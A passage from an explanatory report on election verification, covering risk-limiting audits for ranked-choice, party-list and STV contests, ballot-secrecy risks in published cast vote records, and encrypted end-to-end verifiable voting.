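The original program tracked every order separately and could handle at most six candidates, or 600 orders. With 36 candidates there are about 4 × 10⁴¹. Later in 2024, Ek and colleagues rewrote it to start with groups of orders that share a winner, as RAIRE does, and to split a group only when the sample provides too little evidence against its requirements. In simulated audits of the 36-candidate Minneapolis race, the program finished with 170 groups on average at the default setting. It also handled 55 candidates when the researchers added fictitious ones who received no votes.

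The new version needed about as many ballots as the old one. The table compares the new version with RAIRE, both using ballot polling at a 5% risk limit. In the fourth column, auditors know only who the reported winner is. In the fifth, they also know the winner's lead in the last round, which officials can publish after a hand count. RAIRE uses error-free cast vote records (CVRs).

| Contest | Margin | Ballots | AWAIRE, winner only | AWAIRE, last-round lead | RAIRE |
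| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lismore | 0.44% | 47,208 | 27,204 | 27,282 | 27,186 |
| Aspen council | 1.38% | 2,544 | 2,200 | 2,303 | 2,129 |
| Monaro | 2.43% | 46,236 | 3,446 | 3,245 | 2,850 |
| Maroubra | 10.1% | 46,533 | 286 | 191 | 143 |
| San Francisco mayor | 34.0% | 149,465 | 60 | 24 | 16 |

Auditing without CVRs therefore adds little to the sample in these contests: a small percentage when the race is close and a small number of ballots when it isn't. Linking CVRs to paper reduces the sample more. In Aspen, a comparison audit using RAIRE needed about 240 ballots. Ek and colleagues left comparison audits with AWAIRE to later work, so RAIRE is the better-tested choice where officials have linked records.

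AWAIRE's main advantage is that it can recover from errors in the cast vote records (CVRs). Ek and colleagues relabelled the candidates in the CVRs of two contests so that the reported winner was still correct but the runner-up appeared to have been eliminated first.

| Contest and records | RAIRE | AWAIRE, CVRs ignored | AWAIRE, CVRs used to set the tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strathfield, correct | 5,626 | 6,491 | 6,553 |
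| Strathfield, relabelled | 45,014 | 6,491 | About 20,900 |
| Ballina, correct | 2,737 | 3,777 | 3,707 |
| Ballina, relabelled | Full count | 3,777 | About 8,000 |

Strathfield had 46,644 ballots, so RAIRE came close to a full count there too. Relabelling only the candidates who were eliminated early made no difference to RAIRE. The researchers chose this kind of error partly because it was easy to simulate, and they had no data on how often such errors occur in real records. Officials who distrust their cast vote records could avoid the problem by using AWAIRE without them, but if the records are in fact correct, this means checking about 900 to 1,000 more ballots in these two contests.

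### Auditing Condorcet winners

An audit to confirm a Condorcet winner tests one assertion for each other candidate, namely that more voters rank the winner above that candidate than below. In the 100-voter contest, A's smaller pairwise margin is 10%, the same as the margin under IRV, so the Condorcet and IRV audits would be about the same size.

*Risk-Limiting Audits for Condorcet Elections* (Blom, Stuckey and colleagues, 2023) compared audits under instant-runoff (IRV) and Condorcet rules, using ballots from IRV elections in New South Wales and the United States that all had a Condorcet winner. The expected sample sizes were usually similar, but they differed more in some contests, especially where the second-last elimination decided who won under IRV.

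The two rules can also elect different people. In an example from the same paper, 20,000 voters rank the candidates A, C, B; 19,000 rank them B, C, A; and 5,000 list only C. Under IRV, C is eliminated first and A beats B by 20,000 to 19,000. But C is the Condorcet winner, beating A by 24,000 to 20,000 and B by 25,000 to 19,000. The narrowest margin that auditors must confirm is 2.3% of the ballots for the IRV winner and 9.1% for the Condorcet winner. At a 5% risk limit, a comparison audit that found no errors would need to check about 273 ballots to confirm A's win and 67 to confirm C's. With other sets of ballots, the IRV winner would be easier to audit.

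If no candidate beats all the others, the audit also has to check how the rule resolves the cycle. Ranked Pairs, a Condorcet method, accepts pairwise results from the largest margin to the smallest and skips any result that contradicts those already accepted. In another example, B beats D by 13,000 votes, A beats B by 9,000 and D beats A by 7,000. The method accepts the first two results, which place A above D, and skips the third. Auditors must therefore confirm that the first two margins are both larger than D's margin over A. Each comparison is an assertion about two pairs of candidates, and a single ballot can count towards both margins.

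Blom and colleagues had trouble finding sets of real ballots with no Condorcet winner and used some from STV elections and a public collection of rankings. On these, RAIRE often failed to finish its search for assertions, while audits under Ranked Pairs were more successful. The audits they designed for two other Condorcet methods, Minimax and Smith, generally ended in a full hand count when there was no Condorcet winner, and their audits for Kemeny-Young, also a Condorcet method, were generally impractical too. Minimax is summable, because officials can find its winner by adding up the precincts' pairwise matrices, but it can still be hard to audit from a sample.

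## Can proportional and multi-seat outcomes be audited?

The last seat in a multi-seat contest is often won by a far smaller margin than the others, so it largely determines how many ballots auditors have to read. Party-list elections are otherwise easy to audit, because the seats depend only on party totals. The single transferable vote (STV) is much harder, because a ballot's value changes during the count.

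### Dividing seats between parties

Suppose 10,000 people vote and three parties compete for five seats under the D'Hondt method. Officials divide each party's votes by 1, 2, 3 and so on, and each of the five largest results earns its party a seat.

| Party | Votes | Divided by 2 | Divided by 3 | Divided by 4 | Seats |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 4,800 | 2,400 | 1,600 | 1,200 | 3 |
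| B | 3,100 | 1,550 | 1,033 | 775 | 1 |
| C | 2,100 | 1,050 | 700 | 525 | 1 |

The last seat goes to A, whose votes divided by 3 give 1,600, just ahead of B, whose votes divided by 2 give 1,550. The allocation is right if each party's lowest winning number is larger than every other party's highest losing number. With three parties, this makes six inequalities, and the tightest is the one between A's 1,600 and B's 1,550.

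*Assertion-Based Approaches to Auditing Complex Elections, with Application to Party-List Proportional Elections* gives a recipe for turning any linear inequality of this kind into an assorter:

1. Move everything to one side, so that the inequality reads A/3 − B/2 > 0.
2. Work out what each ballot contributes to that sum. A ballot for A adds 1/3, a ballot for B subtracts 1/2, and any other ballot contributes 0.
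3. Shift and rescale these contributions so that the lowest becomes 0 and a contribution of 0 becomes 1/2. Here it is enough to add 1/2 to each.

A ballot for A then scores 5/6, a ballot for B scores 0 and any other ballot scores 1/2. The average is 0.505, so the inequality holds.

A has 1,700 more votes than B, but switching only 60 ballots from A to B would produce a tie for the last seat. In a plurality contest, switching 60 ballots would cancel a lead of 120 votes, so the audit needs about the same sample size as a plurality contest with a diluted margin of 1.2%. At a 5% risk limit, a ballot-level comparison audit that finds no errors would need to check about 520 ballots.

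The largest-remainder method, also called Hamilton's, multiplies each party's share of the vote by the number of seats. In the example, this entitles A to 2.4 seats, B to 1.55 and C to 1.05. Each party first gets the whole-number part of its entitlement, which fills four seats, and the fifth goes to B for the largest fraction. A and B win two seats each. Auditors have to confirm that B's fraction is larger than A's, which is true if B's share of the vote is greater than A's share minus one fifth. The same procedure gives a ballot for B a score of 1.25, one for C 0.625 and one for A 0. A tie would require switching 150 ballots from B to A. The Sainte-Laguë method works like D'Hondt but divides by 1, 3, 5 and so on, so auditors only have to change the divisors.

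### Small margins in Hesse

The same paper estimates sample sizes for 21 district elections in the German state of Hesse in March 2016. Each district had between 51 and 87 seats and allocated them by the largest remainder method. The estimates assume a 5% risk limit and error-free electronic records.

| What the audit confirms | Smallest sample | Median | Largest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each party's whole-number seats | 8 | 39 | 1,180 |
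| All seats, including those won on fractions | 933 | 7,844 | Full count |

The full count would be in Limburg-Weilburg, where the last party to win an extra seat had a remainder of 24,267 votes and the next party had 24,205, a difference of 62. Each voter there could cast 71 votes, so a single misread ballot could have changed the result.

Hesse's voters can also support individual candidates, and each party's seats go to its candidates with the most votes. Some of these contests between candidates had a margin of one vote. The estimates exclude them because auditing them would probably require a full count too.

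### Why one vote can matter so much in STV

A 2012 council election in Perth and Kinross, Scotland, shows how STV works and why it is difficult to audit. *Graph-Based Audits for Meek Single Transferable Vote Elections* (Heitzmann, 2026) describes the count in one ward, where 3,689 voters elected three councillors. The quota, the number of votes that guarantees a seat, was 923, the smallest whole number that at most three candidates could reach.

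Alan Livingstone had 1,112 first choices, a surplus of 189 over the quota. His transfer value was 189/1,112, or 0.17, so each of his ballots moved to its next choice as 0.17 of a vote. In the third round, Henry Anderson reached 923.37 votes, a surplus of only 0.37, so his ballots kept almost no value.

Andrew Dundas was eliminated next. His ballots skipped Anderson, who already had a seat, and Alan Jack later beat Wilma Lumsden by 14.19 votes. If one person who voted only for Anderson had instead voted only for George Hayton, who was eliminated early, Anderson would have missed the quota in the third round and received some of Dundas's ballots. Anderson's transfer value would then have been at least 0.07 instead of 0.0004. Lumsden belonged to Anderson's party and was the next choice of many of his voters, so she would have taken Jack's seat.

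The RAIRE method that Blom and colleagues designed for IRV cannot handle STV. Under IRV, every ballot that still counts is worth one vote, so the set of remaining candidates determines all the totals, regardless of the order in which the others were eliminated. Under STV, the totals also depend on when each winner reached the quota. An assorter needs a fixed score for each ballot, but a ballot's value under STV depends on how everyone else voted.

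Some versions of STV are less sensitive to timing. Meek's method lets winners keep receiving ballots and recalculates the quota and transfer values as the count proceeds. With the same ballots, it would have elected Lumsden, and the smallest margin auditors had to check would have been about 47 votes. Under Scotland's rule, they would have had to count every ballot.

### The first audits, for two seats

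*A First Approach to Risk-Limiting Audits for Single Transferable Vote Elections* (Blom, Stuckey and colleagues, 2021) avoids having to confirm the exact transfer value by setting limits on it. Suppose 60 voters fill two seats, with a quota of 21. Thirty rank A, then B; 20 rank D, then A, then B; 4 rank C, then A, then B; 2 rank B, then D; and 4 list only C. A is elected immediately with a transfer value of 9/30, or 0.3, and D wins the second seat.

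Auditors need to show that D could not have lost to B. D has 20 first choices, but 36 ballots rank B above D, so an IRV assertion comparing these numbers would fail. However, 30 of those 36 ballots counted first for A and are worth only 9 votes in total after the transfer. With the other 6 ballots, B can never have more than 15 votes, which is fewer than D's 20.

The audit therefore tests three statements:

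- A's first choices reach the quota.
- A's transfer value is below a chosen limit.
- D's lowest possible total is higher than the highest possible total of each losing candidate, if the transfer value is below that limit.

In this example, any limit between 0.3 and about 0.46 works. A higher limit takes fewer ballots to confirm, but it raises B's highest possible total and makes the third statement harder to confirm. The program tries limits in steps of 0.01 and keeps the one expected to require the fewest ballots.

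This approach worked for all four real two-seat contests in Blom and colleagues' data, the 2016 and 2019 Senate elections in Australia's two territories. At a 10% risk limit and with 2 errors per 1,000 ballots, the audits of the two Australian Capital Territory contests needed samples of about 66 and 107 ballots. The approach requires a candidate to reach the quota on first choices. The researchers also recounted ballots from IRV contests as if there had been two seats. In five of those contests, no candidate reached the quota on first choices, and a more general method found a workable audit for only one.

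Blom, Stuckey and colleagues (2024), in *RLAs for 2-Seat STV Elections*, added a lower limit on the transfer value. This guarantees the second winner a minimum number of votes from the first winner's surplus, and reduced the expected sample size by 15% to 19%. They also proposed partial audits, which confirm that some candidates won or lost and leave the others undecided.

### Three and four seats

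*3+ Seat Risk-Limiting Audits for Single Transferable Vote Elections* extends the method to larger contests. Each candidate who wins on first choices has an upper and a lower limit, and the program searches for the best combination. A new assertion can confirm a later winner directly by testing whether the votes she is certain to receive, from earlier winners and from candidates who must be eliminated before her, add up to the quota.

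Researchers tested the method on 513 Scottish council contests from 2017 and 2022, with a 5% risk limit and an error rate of 2 per 1,000 ballots. They counted an audit as workable if it needed no more than 2,500 ballots. The contests averaged just under 5,500 ballots each.

| Winners confirmed | Three-seat contests | Four-seat contests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2% | 2% |
| One | 11% | 10% |
| Two | 29% | 26% |
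| Three | 58% | 30% |
| Four | – | 32% |
| Average sample when all were confirmed | 379 | 635 |

All the winners could be confirmed in 230 of the 513 contests (45%). The share would probably be lower across all STV elections, because the study included only contests in which a candidate reached the quota on first-choice votes.

### Mapping the ways a count could go

The audit method in *STV Audit Graphs* (Heitzmann, 2026) does not require a candidate to win in the first round. A program starts from the reported count and draws a graph of every decision that could have gone differently if the totals were slightly wrong. Each point in the graph records which candidates remain, which have won and when they won. If every path through the graph ends with the same winners, auditors only have to show that the true count follows one of those paths.

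The 2024 city council election in Portland, Oregon, shows the advantage. In District 1, two candidates tied for last place in the sixth round. No sample could confirm which of them should have been eliminated first, but both elimination orders are in the graph and lead to the same three winners.

Heitzmann tested two ways of checking the graph, using records from 26 contests and adding errors to 2% of the ballots. One, a version of the mismatch test from *Doing More With Less*, counts only differences between the paper and the record that affect the decision being tested. The other, called the delta method, also accounts for which candidate each error helps. The table gives some of the sample sizes at a 5% risk limit.

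| Contest | Seats | Ballots | Mismatch test | Delta method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minneapolis Board of Taxation, 2025 | 2 | 106,682 | 425 | 133 |
| Portland District 2, 2024 | 3 | 77,024 | 576 | 308 |
| Portland District 3, 2024 | 3 | 84,356 | Failed | 4,217 |
| Senate, Tasmania, 2025 | 6 | 371,790 | 3,254 | 1,487 |
| Senate, Victoria, 2025 | 6 | 4,101,762 | Failed | 20,508 |
| Senate, Western Australia, 2025 | 6 | 1,622,016 | Failed | 108,134 |

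The mismatch test succeeded in 8 of the 26 contests. Heitzmann deliberately chose a high error rate and notes that real rates are typically below 0.2%, where the test succeeds much more often. The delta method clearly failed only in Cumberland, New South Wales, where 21 votes decided the last round.

The delta method gives better results but a weaker guarantee. It relies on a standard confidence interval that is only approximately accurate, so the 5% is a target, not a proven maximum. Auditors also have to fix the sample size in advance.

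Heitzmann describes this work as the first published risk-limiting audit of a six-seat Senate election, but it is a simulation using vote records that nobody compared with paper ballots. The formulas reduce each ballot's value in proportion to its current value, as Scotland does. The Senate instead divides the surplus by the number of ballot papers, regardless of what each is worth, so a ballot can regain value after a second transfer. The method would need to be adapted to that rule.

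Contests with many candidates can make the graph too large to compute. The program can often remove a group of weak candidates in one step, but not when a strong candidate is close to the quota at the start. In the nine-seat elections in Cambridge, Massachusetts, the race for the last seat is regularly so close that an audit could confirm only the first eight winners.

### Why nobody can easily calculate the margin

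An STV contest has a margin of 1 if changing a single ballot could alter the set of winners. Even deciding whether a contest has a margin of 1 is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly for every large contest. A program has to consider many possible orders of elimination and election. For each order, it has to find the smallest set of ballot changes that would produce it, and each change can also alter the transfer values in later rounds.

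Researchers therefore look for a range that contains the margin. *Towards Computing the Margin of Victory in STV Elections* (Blom, Stuckey and Teague, 2017) introduced programs that find upper and lower limits, but these programs gave exact margins only for small contests. *Efficient Lower Bounding of Single Transferable Vote Election Margins* (Blom, Ek and Stuckey, 2025) made the lower limits faster to compute and often higher. For Victoria's 2025 Senate election, Heitzmann's graph shows that the margin is at least 11,500 ballots, and another program found a way to change the result with about 16,000.

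The original mismatch test needs only a lower limit. For Victoria, auditors would have to show that fewer than 11,500 of the 4.1 million records are wrong. If every sampled record matched its ballot, a sample of about 1,070 would be enough at a 5% risk limit.

### Checking Australia's Senate records

Real records contain errors, and 11,500 ballots are only 0.28% of Victoria's total. Since 2021, Australian law has required officials to compare a sample of Senate ballot papers with their electronic records. This estimates the error rate, but it has no risk limit and does not test whether the reported winners actually won.

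The earlier Australian check found four errors on 1,510 ballot papers. If those papers were a random sample, the true error rate could have been as high as about 0.6% at 95% confidence. In a contest the size of Victoria's, that would be about 25,000 wrong records, more than twice the number known to be safe. Most of the errors would probably not favour the same candidate, but the error rate alone cannot rule that out. *Random errors are not necessarily politically neutral* adds that a misread number can invalidate a ballot, which does more harm to candidates whose supporters rank many people.

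Officials could instead use a Bayesian audit, which works for STV as it does for IRV. Its guarantee is weaker than a risk limit, which applies to every possible wrong outcome. If auditors stop when the reported winners lose in fewer than 5% of the simulated counts, that 5% is an average over all the elections they assumed were plausible before the audit. A particular wrong outcome can have a much higher chance of passing, especially if the contest was close and auditors check the result after every draw.

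### What officials can audit today

Officials can run risk-limiting audits of party-list elections that use the D'Hondt, Sainte-Laguë or Hamilton method. If the last seat is too close for a sample to settle, they can still confirm most of the others.

For STV, I would rely on the methods with a proven risk limit only where officials have linked cast vote records and a candidate reaches the quota on first choices. These methods can usually confirm two-seat contests and could confirm a little under half of the Scottish contests with three or four seats. Audit graphs could extend this to more contests if the records are accurate enough for the mismatch test. No tested method yet follows the Senate's own transfer rule for six-seat elections, so a risk limit there would still require a full count from the paper ballots.

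## Does publishing ranked ballots endanger the secret ballot?

FairVote could expose the wrong winner in Oakland only because the county had released its cast vote records (CVRs). Ballot-level comparison audits, which require checking the fewest ballots, also use these records. Both are good reasons to publish every CVR. But a ranked ballot can have a ranking that no other ballot shares, so someone who knows that ranking can find the ballot in the file.

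Publishing ballots can harm voters in two ways. Someone buying or coercing votes can tell a voter to mark her ballot in a pattern that later proves how she voted. A voter nobody has bribed or threatened can also lose her secrecy if she is the only person in her precinct with a certain type of ballot. The first risk arises mainly with ranked ballots, but the second exists under any voting rule.

### Signing a ballot with minor candidates

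Suppose 13 candidates run and each voter may rank five. There are 13 × 12 × 11 × 10 × 9 = 154,440 ways to fill all five ranks. A vote buyer who wants A ranked first can choose from 12 × 11 × 10 × 9 = 11,880 orders for the other four ranks. He assigns each seller a different order, preferably an unusual mix of minor candidates, and pays her if a ballot with A first and that order appears in the published file.

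This is known as the Italian attack. *Votes Can Be Confidently Bought in Some Ranked Ballot Elections* (Williams, Baltz and Stewart, 2024) reports that a 1994 paper suggested a similar scheme may have been used in Italian villages. Shuffling the ballots does not prevent the attack, as *A Liquid Perspective on Democratic Choice* (2020) points out, because the ranking itself identifies the ballot.

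The buyer's main risk is that another voter happens to choose the order he assigned, which could lead him to pay a seller who ignored his instructions. If 200 other people in the precinct put A first and fill the remaining ranks at random, the chance that at least one of them matches a given order is 1.7%. If the file covers a whole city without precinct labels, and 50,000 people put A first, the chance is about 98.5%. Real voters cluster on popular orders, so a buyer who picks unusual ones faces a lower risk than these figures suggest.

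Under IRV, such signatures don't help the rivals of A, the buyer's candidate, while A is still in the race, because the lower rankings count only if A is eliminated. Under Borda, the same pattern would give those rivals points. A long plurality ballot can also carry a signature in its votes on minor contests, but officials can break it up by publishing each contest separately. They can't split a single ranking this way without losing information that the count may need.

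### How many patterns go unused

Williams and colleagues estimated how many possible patterns voters would leave unused. They assumed every pattern is equally likely, which understates the buyer's opportunities because real voters use fewer patterns.

Williams and colleagues' main example is Oakland's 2022 mayoral election, which had ten candidates, about 125,000 voters and five ranks. If the published file showed which columns each voter skipped, there would be 63,590 possible patterns, and about 14% would go unused. With ten ranks there would be more than 234 million, and almost any pattern a vote buyer assigned would be unique. They calculate that a buyer who wanted 1,500 verifiable votes would have to pay about 10,710 people if there were five ranks, but only 1,501 if there were ten.

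The five-rank figure overstates what the buyer could do. Only 5,508 patterns put his candidate first, so on the same assumptions he could verify no more than about 770 votes. Oakland also published less detail than the example assumes.

In San Francisco's six-candidate 2019 mayoral race, more than 95% of randomly chosen patterns in a simulation matched no genuine ballot. Most contests leave a vote buyer far fewer unused patterns. Among 36 IRV elections for public office, the median share of possible patterns that voters had used was almost 98%.

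Williams and colleagues know of no case of anyone buying votes this way under IRV. However, a voter in Aspen, Colorado, found his own ballot in the data from the 2009 IRV election, and he identified other people's ballots by also exploiting other weaknesses.

### Voters who are alone in the results

*Privacy Violations in Election Results* (Kuriwaki, Lewis and Morse, 2023) measures how many people would lose the secrecy of their vote without making any deal. The study uses records from the 2020 general election in Maricopa County, Arizona, and groups voters by precinct, voting method and ballot style (the set of contests on the ballot). All three appear in both the ballot records and the lists of who voted.

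If everyone in a group makes the same choice, anyone with the list of voters knows how each of them voted. Suppose ten people voted in person in a precinct. If all ten chose the same candidate for president, their presidential votes are no longer secret. But if six of them also voted for a tax and four left that question blank, publishing all ten complete ballots would not show which six supported the tax.

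If the candidates have support w₁, w₂ and so on, the expected number of exposed voters in a group of N is N(w₁ᴺ + w₂ᴺ + …). With a 70–30 split, that is 0.85 for a group of five but less than 0.01 for a group of 22.

| What officials publish | Voters with at least one exposed vote | Share of 2,089,563 voters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Totals by precinct | 19 | 0.0009% |
| Totals by precinct and voting method | 1,088 | 0.05% |
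| Every ballot | 3,492 | 0.17% |

Maricopa already publishes totals by precinct and voting method, so releasing every ballot would expose about 2,400 people beyond those the totals already expose. Of the 3,492 exposed ballots, 86% were either provisional ballots, which officials give to people whose eligibility they still have to check, or ballots limited to federal contests. Together, these two types made up 0.6% of all ballots. The risk was two to five times as high in the county's 2022 primary, which had fewer voters per precinct.

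Ballots have also been exposed outside such studies. The Texas Tribune's *Texas officials compromised ballot secrecy as they increased election transparency* (2024) reports that a news site published what it said was the primary ballot of Matt Rinaldi, a former chair of the state's Republican Party. The Tribune and another newsroom confirmed that public records could be used to link a specific person to a ballot.

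### Records that anyone could put back in order

Kuriwaki and colleagues left out the order in which people voted, which can expose far more voters. *DVSorder* (Crimmins, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) describes a flaw in Dominion's precinct scanners, which parts of 21 states used in 2022. The scanners numbered ballots from a fixed cycle of a million random-looking numbers. Every scanner of a given model used the same cycle and chose only its starting point at random. Anyone who worked out the cycle could sort the published records into the order in which the ballots were cast.

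Matching names to ballots also requires knowing when each person voted. Many scanners display a running count, so a man who votes right after his wife can see her position in the sequence. Poll watchers can write down names in order, and some places release video of people using the scanner.

The researchers reported the flaw to Dominion in August 2022. Corrected software received federal certification in March 2023, but Georgia postponed the update. San Francisco was still publishing exploitable records in March 2024 because staff had removed the number from one field but left a copy in another.

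In *An Algorithmic Failure Beneath the Secret Ballot*, Springer (2026) reports that an AI coding tool, given the published research, recovered the casting order of 1.52 million ballots from Georgia's May 2026 primary. Using public files alone, he could match about 1% of early in-person voters to a ballot with certainty, because each was the only voter of that party, precinct and ballot type on a given day. He reports that adding check-in records and scanner logs let him match most of the 650 early in-person voters in Heard County. A commenter on his post objects that people do not always scan their ballots in the order they checked in, and that Springer cannot confirm his matches. The objection weakens the Heard County result more than the 1% result, which does not depend on check-in order.

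### Small average risk, serious individual harm

Supporters of publication can point out that releasing every ballot in Maricopa would have exposed at least one vote cast by about 1 voter in 600. Officials could prevent much of this exposure by reporting provisional ballots as ordinary in-person ones. Vote buyers also have simpler options than asking for a signature ranking. According to CBS News' *Voting equipment flaw could link Georgia voters to their ballots, experts say*, Gabriel Sterling of the Georgia secretary of state's office argues that mail ballots are easier to exploit. Many states also allow voters to share photographs of their marked ballots.

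But the risk in Maricopa varied widely around the average, and about a quarter of provisional voters had a vote at risk. The study also excluded ranked contests and voters who deliberately prove how they voted. The lack of known vote-buying is weak evidence, because both sides of such a deal want to hide it, and a threat can work if the voter merely believes that someone will check. Officials also can't recall a published file after researchers find a flaw in it.

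The evidence supports publishing full ballot records for ranked contests with three or four candidates, provided officials remove the casting order and protect very small groups, but not publishing them by precinct for contests with 13 candidates and five ranks.

Courts have recently favoured disclosure. In April 2026, Pennsylvania's Supreme Court ruled unanimously that Lycoming County's cast vote records (CVRs) from the 2020 presidential election are public. WPSU's *Pennsylvania Supreme Court ruling on cast vote records creates uncertainty for counties* (2026) reports the justices' reasoning that when everyone in a precinct votes the same way, their votes are already exposed without CVRs. AP's *Pennsylvania court grants public access to voting data* (2026) reports that Lycoming randomizes its records and that the court left open what should happen where records clearly identify voters.

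A judge in Michigan ruled that the state could not hide every voter's method of voting to protect a few people in small precincts. He ordered a hearing to seek a compromise, according to WVPE's *Judge* (2026). Minnesota's legislature was more cautious after the Dominion disclosure and allowed officials to withhold data likely to link votes to voters.

### Merging, hiding and shuffling

German officials merge any precinct with fewer than 50 votes into another. This keeps every vote in the results, but observers can no longer check the small precinct's total. Many Colorado counties instead delete the votes from records in groups of fewer than ten. In Maricopa, hiding groups of five or fewer would have prevented 65% of the exposures. Preventing all of them would have required a threshold of 31 and affected more than 11,000 voters who were not at risk. Deleting votes can also make an independent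 IRV count useless in a contest as close as Oakland's.

North Carolina changes some published results by secret random amounts. Its election board warns that the candidate who leads in those figures may not be the certified winner, so nobody can use them to check a close outcome.

Merging only the smallest precincts does little against signatures. Removing precinct labels from all the rankings does much more, as the difference between 1.7% and 98.5% shows. Officials could still publish each precinct's first-choice totals, and anyone could check that they add up to the first choices in the combined file, but observers could no longer check lower preferences precinct by precinct.

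Shuffling the records has few drawbacks if staff do it properly. Deleting the ballot numbers is not enough, because the order of the rows can still reveal the sequence of the ballots. It also prevents anyone from matching a CVR to its ballot image. Crimmins and colleagues offer a program that gives each ballot a new random number, uses the same number in every file and sorts the records by it. For a ballot-level audit, officials would also need to keep a private list linking the new numbers to the paper ballots, and commit to it before drawing the sample.

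Georgia's election director told counties in July 2026 to redact ballot record numbers before uploading files. The secretary of state's office later began working with a vendor to scramble the records. A proposal to have poll workers shuffle the paper ballots before scanning them failed shortly before early voting. Cherokee County's elections director estimated that the extra staff would cost her county $80,000, according to The Georgia Sun's *Unusual proposal requiring Georgia election workers to ‘shuffle’ ballots at the polls*. None of these steps would keep a voter's choices from serving as a signature, since they leave those choices unchanged.

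### Publishing less of each ranking

If voters could rank only three of the 13 candidates, a vote buyer could prescribe only 132 full orders below A, instead of 11,880. Anyone could still repeat the count exactly. But voters whose three choices were all eliminated early would have no say in the remaining rounds, and the limit could change who wins.

Officials can also leave out which columns a voter skipped. In San Francisco's mayoral race, this would have reduced the possible patterns from 13,326 to 1,956. Outsiders would then have to trust officials to treat skipped columns as the law requires, which officials failed to do in Oakland.

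Another option is to publish only the rankings of candidates who mattered in the count. Suppose each of the four leading candidates has more first choices than the other nine combined. The nine must all be eliminated before any of the four, because they can never hold more votes than their combined first choices. Officials could delete the nine from every record and move the remaining choices up. A buyer would then have only 16 patterns below A, including those that stop early. Anyone could use the first-choice totals to confirm that removing the nine was safe, and could run the remaining rounds, but only officials would know whether they had edited each record correctly. If a fifth candidate were too strong to remove, there would be 65 patterns.

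Publishing only IRV's minimum summary gives voters limited protection. For 13 candidates, the summary is a table of up to 53,248 entries, which anyone can use to repeat every round. Anyone can also add and subtract entries to find how many ballots rank A, B, C and D in the top four, in any order, and E fifth. These counts divide full ballots into 6,435 groups, each defined by a fifth choice and the four candidates ranked above it, and the counts for earlier ranks divide them further. In a small precinct, a prescribed ballot would often still stand out. A single table for the whole contest would hide it better, but neither a precinct table nor a contest-wide one lets auditors compare an individual record with its paper ballot.

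### Audits that keep the records private

A ballot-polling audit doesn't require cast vote records, and AWAIRE extends this to instant-runoff voting. Observers see only the sampled ballots. If auditors draw 600 of 100,000 ballots, a vote seller's signature ranking has about a 0.6% chance of appearing, which is too low for a buyer to rely on.

Keeping the records private adds little work to the audit of a landslide, but in a contest as close as Aspen's council race, auditors may have to read most of the ballots instead of less than a tenth. Outsiders also cannot rerun the count themselves, so an error like Oakland's might go unnoticed if officials never audit the contest.

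Officials who want the smaller sample that a comparison audit allows could commit to the full set of ballot records and show observers only the records of the sampled ballots. But observers would then need some other proof, perhaps a cryptographic one, that the full set produces the announced winner.

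## Can anyone check a count in which the ballots stay encrypted?

Anyone can check the proofs that cryptographic voting systems publish with their encrypted ballots, without seeing how an individual voted. *End-to-end verifiability* divides the work into three checks:

- Cast as intended: the voter checks that her encrypted ballot contains her choice.
- Recorded as cast: she checks that the same encrypted ballot is on a public list.
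- Counted as recorded: anyone checks that the ballots on the list produce the announced result.

A system that allows all three checks is end-to-end verifiable. Such a system is software-independent, and Bernhard and colleagues add that relying on its results doesn't require trusting the hardware, staff or vendor either. But the three checks would not expose ballots added in the names of people who never voted. *RemoteVote and SAFE Vote* (2021) therefore also requires that observers can confirm that the count includes only eligible votes. Many places partly meet this requirement by publishing a list of everyone who voted.

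### What voters have to check themselves

The voter keeps a receipt, usually a short code computed from her encrypted ballot, and looks for it on the public list. The receipt must not reveal her choice, or she could use it to sell her vote. *Publicly Understandable Electronic Voting* (2026) points out that this makes it difficult to convince her that the receipt matches her choice.

Helios, a web-based voting system, solves this by letting voters test the encryption. The voter's computer encrypts her choice and displays the resulting code. She then either casts the ballot or challenges it. If she challenges it, the computer reveals the random number it used, and she can repeat the encryption on another device to see whether she gets the same code. The challenged ballot is no longer secret, so she can't cast it and starts again. *A Protocol for Cast-as-Intended Verifiability with a Second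 Device* (2023) names Estonia's internet voting system as another system with such a check. An Estonian voter can scan a code with her phone to see the vote the system received.

Challenges work like an audit in which voters choose the sample. If voters challenge 1% of ballots at random, an attacker who alters 500 ballots has less than a 1% chance of going undetected. If he needs to alter only 16, enough to overturn the 30-vote margin in the Pennsylvania House race, his chance is about 85%.

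Voters' checks can also fail if two people get the same receipt. Both voters find their code on the list, and the attacker can put his own ballot in the second voter's place. *Towards end-to-end verifiable online voting* (2019) lists protection against these "clash attacks" as part of verifiability.

### Adding votes without decrypting them

Homomorphic tallying means adding votes while they are encrypted and decrypting only the totals. A common method is exponential ElGamal, which uses powers of a number g and keeps only the remainder after dividing by a prime p. The secret key is a number x, and the public key is h = g^x. To encrypt a vote m, the voter's computer picks a random number r and publishes the pair

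(g^r, g^m × h^r).

Because r is random, two votes for the same candidate look different. Multiplying two pairs, first number by first and second by second, gives

(g^(r₁+r₂), g^(m₁+m₂) × h^(r₁+r₂)),

which is an encryption of m₁ + m₂.

For example, if p = 23, g = 2 and x = 6, then 2⁶ is 64, which leaves a remainder of 18 when divided by 23, so h = 18. Real elections use numbers with hundreds of digits, because with numbers this small anyone could find x by trial and error. Three people vote, each casting 1 for A or 0 against.

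| Voter | Vote | r | Published pair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | (8, 3) |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | (16, 4) |
| 3 | 1 | 7 | (13, 12) |
| Product of the pairs | | | (8, 6) |

To decrypt the product, officials raise its first number to the power x, which gives 8⁶ and leaves 13. They then find the number that leaves 6 when 13 is multiplied by it. That number is 4, and since 4 = 2², A has two votes. Finding the last exponent requires a search, but even a national vote total is small enough for a computer to find quickly.

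Anyone who held x could also decrypt individual ballots, so several trustees share it. If x is 6, one trustee might hold 2 and another 4. The first publishes 18, the remainder when 8² is divided by 23, and the second publishes 2, the remainder for 8⁴. Multiplying 18 by 2 gives 36, which leaves a remainder of 13, the number officials need, and neither trustee has revealed her share. Each also publishes a proof that she used the correct share. In threshold decryption, the shares are designed so that a set number of trustees, such as any two of three, can decrypt the total.

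*Design of Distributed Voting Systems* (2017) notes that the method can't add up candidates' names. A ballot therefore needs a separate encrypted 0 or 1 for each candidate.

### Proving that a hidden vote is legal

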